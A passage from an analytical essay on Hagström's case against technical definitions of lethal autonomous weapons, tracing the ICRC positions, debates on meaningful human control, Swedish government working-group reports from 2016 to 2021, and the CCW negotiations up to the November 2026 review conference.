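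Hagström could reply that adaptation also comes in degrees, since even an autopilot adjusts to a shifting load. That is true, but a rule on adaptation could apply to targeting alone. One speaker at Versoix similarly suggested allowing a system to learn in some functions while keeping others under strict limits. A technical criterion is therefore conceivable for at least one kind of unacceptable weapon, but it would miss every weapon with fixed software, including many that people worry about.

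### Drawing lines on a continuum

Laws often draw lines on a continuum. Speed limits are an example, since the danger of driving rises steadily with speed. Hagström's best answer is that autonomy, unlike speed, has no unit. However, a rule could use other quantities that do have units, such as the time between activation and attack or the size of the area a weapon may search. Musco Eklund reports that the ICRC has suggested limits of this kind, along with limits on targets, tasks and surroundings. Hagström has little reason to object to such limits, since he wants requirements on use and only denies that a line is possible "from a technical perspective".

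UNIDIR recommends another approach, in which states first describe all autonomous weapons broadly, then identify the problematic uses, and only then decide what to do about them. The description does not have to separate good weapons from bad ones. Hagström makes his task harder than it needs to be by expecting one definition both to describe the weapons and to separate the good from the bad. A recent ICRC paper (2026) keeps the two tasks apart, dealing with the definition first and the ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons later.

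At Versoix, participants disagreed about whether states needed a line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons. One thought states could define the weapons of concern and "draw a red line". Another replied that highly automated weapons raise similar questions and that fully autonomous ones might never exist. A third approach was to rely on existing law and improve the legal reviews of new weapons that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires. Critics answered that each state carries out these reviews alone and with little transparency. Hagström's requirements would have the same problem if each state judged its own weapons by them.

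### The ICRC's 2021 position

In 2021 the ICRC went beyond its working definition and asked for new binding rules. The ICRC (2022) recommends that states expressly rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, notably because their effects are indiscriminate. The ban would cover weapons that are unpredictable because of how they are designed or how people use them.

The proposed rule comes close to limiting a weapon's use to Hagström's design space. A naval gun may behave predictably at sea but unpredictably in a harbour full of small boats, and the rule would forbid using it in the harbour without banning the gun itself. Predictability is also a matter of degree, so states would still have to decide how much is enough. But they would be judging how a particular weapon behaves in particular conditions, which testers can investigate.

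Besides predictability, the ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to regulate the design and use of the rest, according to *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, a summary by Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty article. Such a rule would ban even a perfectly reliable sentry gun that shoots intruders. Hagström's requirements include no such ban, because they address malfunction and misuse, and this gun does what its makers intended. The ban also needs no measure of autonomy beyond the broad definition, since it depends on what the weapon is for.

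### Is "meaningful human control" any clearer?

Many states and campaigners would rather define the control that people must keep than define the technology. Musco Eklund compared how nine of the main participants in the debate use the phrase "meaningful human control". She found recurring elements, including control of the context, understanding of the weapon and its surroundings, predictability, and the ability to supervise and intervene.

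They disagree on the specifics. The iPRAW panel wants an operator to be able to intervene at any time. The ICRC asks for "sufficient" time to do so. The United States accepts that people can make the necessary legal judgements before they activate the weapon. BONUS would fail the iPRAW test but could pass the American one. Musco Eklund concludes that the concept is not yet defined well enough to support any regulation. Hagström helped supervise her work, so it is not fully independent support for his scepticism, but she documents the disagreements in detail.

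She considers the objection that vague terms such as "unnecessary suffering" already work in humanitarian law. She answers that these are general principles for all weapons, while states would use "meaningful human control" to restrict one category of weapon that has no agreed definition. That is a good argument against combining two vague terms in one rule. It is weaker against a general duty to keep human control over every use of force, because that duty would not require a definition of autonomous weapons.

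Hagström's own terms are also imprecise, since he does not say how reliable a weapon must be or how much training is enough. Still, testers can measure how often a weapon hits the wrong object under stated conditions, and states could debate what rate is acceptable.

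## Did his ideas reach Swedish policy and the United Nations talks?

Hagström's ideas reached Swedish policy papers, and official reports partly document how. He sat on two government working groups between 2019 and 2021 and wrote the section on technology in the second group's report. His influence on the United Nations talks is much harder to show. He spoke at a side event in Geneva, Sweden made similar arguments in the talks, and states adopted a principle consistent with one of his complaints. But no known source credits him with any wording in a CCW document.

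### The 2016 working group

Ola Engdahl, then at the Swedish Defence University, led Sweden's first working group on LAWS. The group presented its report in November 2016, eight months after Versoix. According to FRND, the group concluded that nobody could define LAWS in technical terms, because partly autonomous weapons already existed and autonomy is not a single technology. The group held that a definition had to start from the law, and should address how people use and control a weapon and whether responsibility for a decision to attack can be traced.

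Hagström had argued much the same in March and June of that year. Neither of the two later Swedish reports lists the members of the 2016 group, so the similarity could come from Hagström or from a view Swedish defence experts already shared.

Inger Österdahl writes in *Laws on LAWS (Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems)* that "automatic" and "autonomous" mean the same thing for a technical system, and that people often call a complex system with many automated functions autonomous. This is almost exactly Hagström's position, although the article never names him. Its footnote refers to the 2016 working group, so the idea had probably entered a government paper within months of his talk.

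The group could not agree on what states should do about LAWS. *Ett effektivt förbud mot dödliga autonoma vapensystem* (2021), a later report to the same delegation, Folkrätts- och nedrustningsdelegationen (FRND), summarises the arguments on both sides. Some favoured relying on existing law, which already forbids weapons that cannot comply with it and requires states to review new ones. They added that automation may help soldiers obey the law.

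The arguments for new rules included that humanitarian law rests on a tacit assumption of human control, that leaving life-and-death decisions to machines could erode respect for human dignity, and that governments might resort to force more easily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers. Another was that it is hard to ensure that a complex weapon will be predictable in complex surroundings, and that states have no common guidelines for reviewing one. Hagström also stresses the difficulty of ensuring predictability, but here it was used to support new regulation. People could therefore reject a technical definition and still support changing the law.

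### Ahlström's report of 2020

In October 2019, FRND set up a second group and asked it how Sweden could best pursue an "effective ban" on LAWS that are incompatible with international law. Christer Ahlström, director of the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, chaired the group, and Hagström was one of the 12 other members. The members did not agree on the report's content, so Ahlström submitted it in his own name and is solely responsible for the text.

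Even so, the chapter on technology follows Hagström closely. It equates "automatic" with "autonomous", rejects human words for machines, and explains that a system becomes unpredictable outside its design space. It also calls the design space the system's "universe", as Hagström does, and the term is unusual enough to make a coincidence unlikely. He may not have written the chapter, since two other FOI employees belonged to the group.

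Ahlström uses a car's cruise control to explain why weapons need rules for their use. Somebody has to make sure the car stays within the system's design space. Armed forces do the same for homing missiles, torpedoes and air-defence systems through regulations and instructions. Since civilian and military automation do not differ in principle, FRND's report concludes that meaningful human control cannot concern weapons alone.

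The other main example is artillery. When armies introduced it, critics said firing blind went against the ethics of the time. Ahlström describes an artillery shell as a simple autonomous weapon, because nobody controls it between firing and impact, which can take more than a minute. He argues that artillery is no longer controversial because armies have developed ways to establish where a target is and whether they may lawfully attack it. They control the weapon before firing by checking the equipment and the situation and estimating the consequences.

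Like the aerial torpedo, a shell does not search for a target. But Ahlström adds that armed forces have similar methods for homing missiles, and that these restrict the missiles to situations where the effects are foreseeable. He expects more complex weapons to require more extensive methods and a more complex Article 36 review.

### From definition to human control

Ahlström observed that by 2020 the debate had moved away from defining LAWS. Some proposed definitions described machines with self-awareness, while others described weapons that identify and select targets, as homing missiles had done for decades. He thought a technical definition that included future weapons but excluded existing ones was probably impossible. Many states and organisations had therefore begun to discuss how people control the technology.

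Ahlström divides this control into control over the situation, the technology and the use of the weapon. When a weapon flies far and stays active for hours, more time and distance separate a person's decision from its effect, and the person knows less about what the weapon will meet. In his account, control means keeping these uncertainties small enough for an operator to judge whether an attack will be lawful.

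States disagreed about how to do this, and some thought restrictions programmed during development could be enough. The United States and France criticised the term "human control" because people could read it as a demand for remote control. An enemy who jams radio links also gives armed forces a reason to automate more, while making it harder for them to supervise the automated functions.

Humanitarian law has no explicit rule that people must control a weapon continuously. But FRND cites the 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines, which forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. The convention names a weapon and sets a time limit, so it did not have to define autonomy. That approach is easier for mines than for a category as varied as LAWS.

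Ahlström concluded that existing law was essentially sufficient. He recommended that Sweden promote a CCW document interpreting what sufficient human control requires. As a later step, Sweden could propose a preventive ban on using fully autonomous anti-personnel weapons that cannot distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones.

Ahlström's reasons were partly military and diplomatic. According to the report, autonomous functions are probably necessary for Sweden's defence against an attacker with larger forces, and Ahlström doubted that rules could be effective without Russia, the United States and China. Someone could accept Hagström's technical argument and still weigh these interests differently.

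### What Hagström wrote in 2021

The foreign ministry appointed a third group in November 2020, under the former disarmament ambassador Eva Walder. Hagström was a member and signed its report in April 2021. All the members endorsed the report, although they disagreed on some questions. Individual members also wrote summaries of the background material, which did not bind the other members. Hagström's summary, on technology, is the clearest documented link between his ideas and Swedish policy work.

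Another reason Hagström gives for not basing rules on technology is that it changes, so a description of today's machines is seldom useful for tomorrow's. He suggests that rules should require predictability instead, because people can take responsibility only for consequences they can sufficiently foresee. A weapon's predictability depends on its algorithms and technical quality, but also on how well its operators understand it, how the organisation works with it, and where they use it.

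Hagström therefore wants requirements on software, training, and the situations, time periods and geographic areas in which people may use a system. He thinks lawyers could use them in Article 36 reviews. This goes further than his Versoix summary because he himself now proposes measurable limits on time and area.

The group's joint conclusions are similar to Hagström's ideas in several places. Its members thought that states could not rely on technical definitions because AI was developing so quickly. They also noted that inspectors can trace fissile material from its source to the finished product and detect the effects of a nuclear test, but have no comparable way to trace the spread of autonomy. The group therefore emphasised "positive obligations", things that states must do, such as maintaining a clear chain of command and using weapons predictably.

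But the 2021 report also supports prohibitions. Walder's group thought a treaty could ban LAWS that cannot respect distinction, proportionality and precaution. It recommended that Sweden first seek a political declaration and a code of conduct, and then a new CCW protocol that would ban or clearly regulate such weapons. The members disagreed about whether a ban could work if the states able to build these weapons did not join.

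The group repeatedly noted that negotiators must know what a ban covers. Banning weapons that are "incompatible with international law" avoids a technical definition, but it does not identify the weapons. This is a legal version of the problem Hagström had raised about technical definitions. Since the law already forbids unlawful use of any weapon, a new treaty would add most if it explained how to recognise a weapon that cannot be used lawfully.

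### Hagström and SIPRI in Geneva

Hagström's best-documented appearance in Geneva was at the SIPRI side event in April 2018. Digital Watch reports that he called "AI", "autonomy" and "automation" buzzwords that mean nothing to a technician, and described AI as "a solution to problems we don't know how to solve yet".

He also said that perfect predictability is impossible for autonomous weapons. Reviewers cannot test every set of conditions, but he thought a state should at least understand what a weapon might do and make sure that the people controlling it are trained and competent. He stressed extensive testing for the same reason. His later demand for predictability therefore cannot have meant certainty, and somebody still has to decide how much unpredictability is acceptable.

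Two other speakers raised practical obstacles. Netta Goussac of the ICRC said that few states had developed a procedure for reviewing weapons. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 said that to control a weapon, people need accurate information about its timeframe, surroundings and objectives, which they do not always have. Without it, even a trained operator may be unable to foresee an attack's effects.

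Hagström had also peer-reviewed SIPRI's survey of autonomy in weapons the year before. SIPRI's researchers looked separately at autonomy in tasks such as moving, finding targets and working with other machines, instead of giving each weapon an overall level. This fits his doubts about levels of autonomy, but it would be wrong to credit him with the approach, because others designed the study.

### Sweden's presentations and the guiding principles

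The Swedish delegation presented an existing weapon with automated features to the Group of Governmental Experts in 2018, to stimulate discussion of what is distinctive about LAWS, and presented another in 2019. Sweden wanted to show that both weapons met the requirements of humanitarian law, and to remind states of their duty to review new weapons.

FRND's report names neither the weapons nor the speakers. Its appendix lists BONUS, the Meteor air-to-air missile and the RBS 15 anti-ship missile among weapons that Sweden makes alone or with others, but does not connect them with the presentations. Showing existing weapons to people who want to define future ones fits Hagström's argument. But a country with an arms industry also has its own reasons to show them, so the presentations only parallel his views unless there is evidence that he helped prepare them.

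The Group agreed on ten "possible guiding principles" in 2018. Under one of them, states should not anthropomorphise emerging technologies in the area of LAWS when developing policy measures. Hagström had complained about such anthropomorphising at Versoix two years earlier, and this principle resembles his writing more closely than any of the others.

About 80 states took part in the Group, however, and others had similar concerns. When the chair collected national comments in 2020, several states stressed that weapons are tools without agency and that machines are not moral agents. Their reasons were probably as much legal as technical. If a machine is treated as having made a decision, a commander may try to blame it, and under another of the principles, accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

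In August 2019 the Group added an eleventh principle, on the interaction between people and machines. Under this principle, the interaction should ensure that any use of LAWS complies with international law, and its form should depend on the operational context and on the characteristics of the weapon system as a whole. The CCW's member states endorsed all eleven principles that November. The principles do not define LAWS, although the Group's first mandate, in 2016, included considering a working definition.

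Sweden commented on nine of the principles in August 2020. *Laws on LAWS (Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems)* describes these comments, several of which are close to Hagström's views. Sweden wanted rules and training for any complex system, and thought limits on targets, space and time would probably be important. It also argued that meaningful control is almost as hard to ensure for dangerous civilian machines as for weapons, which is similar to Hagström's comparison with aircraft and railways.

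In its comments, Sweden was stricter than Hagström on two points. It recommended "only strictly technical terms" for machines, while he accepts that words normally used for people are often practical. It also wanted weapons so predictable and reliable that operators can always be certain the weapons will work as intended, a standard he had called impossible two years earlier.

### The rolling text and Sweden's two tiers

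From 2024 the Group worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair revised after each round of talks. The November 2024 version characterised a LAWS as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify a target, select it, or both, and can also engage (attack) it, without a human user intervening in these tasks.

The "and/or" reduces the old problem of whether selecting a target includes detecting or recognising it. The wording covers a weapon that recognises tanks by itself and fires at them, whether or not this counts as "selecting" them. It excludes a system that finds targets but leaves the attack to a person.

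This characterisation is much closer to the ICRC's working definition than to the idea of a machine that sets its own goals. It does not depend on a level of autonomy or on a distinction between automatic and autonomous machines. Hagström's old objection still applies if the characterisation is treated as a list of weapons to ban, because on a plain reading it covers BONUS and many homing missiles. It works better as a description of the weapons that rules on human control would apply to.

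Sweden now supports a "two-tier" approach, which it set out in 2022 in a joint paper with Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. States would outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and would regulate other weapons with autonomous features so that people can use them lawfully.

The boundary between the tiers depends on what people do, as Hagström would prefer. But few armed forces would want a weapon that nobody controls at all, so the first tier may cover very little. Most difficult cases, such as a drone that its crew cannot recall after launching it into a town, would probably fall into the second tier. States would still have to settle how much control is enough, a question Sweden left for further analysis in its 2020 comments.

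### The decision of November 2026

The Group adopted its report in September 2026. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) calls the report heavily watered down and blames the United States and Russia. Løvold favours binding rules and openly criticises both countries, but also gives a detailed account of how the wording changed at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference two months later.

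A clear majority at the conference first backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. But the CCW decides by consensus, so one state can block a text. By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". They also debated whether the result should mainly clarify existing law and add new rules only where necessary, the same question that had divided Engdahl's group in Stockholm ten years before.

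Supporters of a treaty made repeated concessions during Friday night. At about two in the morning they offered to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", without settling whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". States eventually agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose content and legal status remain open. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, likewise reports that the conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

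In Løvold's account of the conference, delegates argued about whether to negotiate, whether the result would be binding and whether it would contain new law. Løvold does not mention the line between automatic and autonomous weapons, although Hagström had expected the definition to be the obstacle. A better definition would probably not have changed the outcome, since the head of the Russian delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations.
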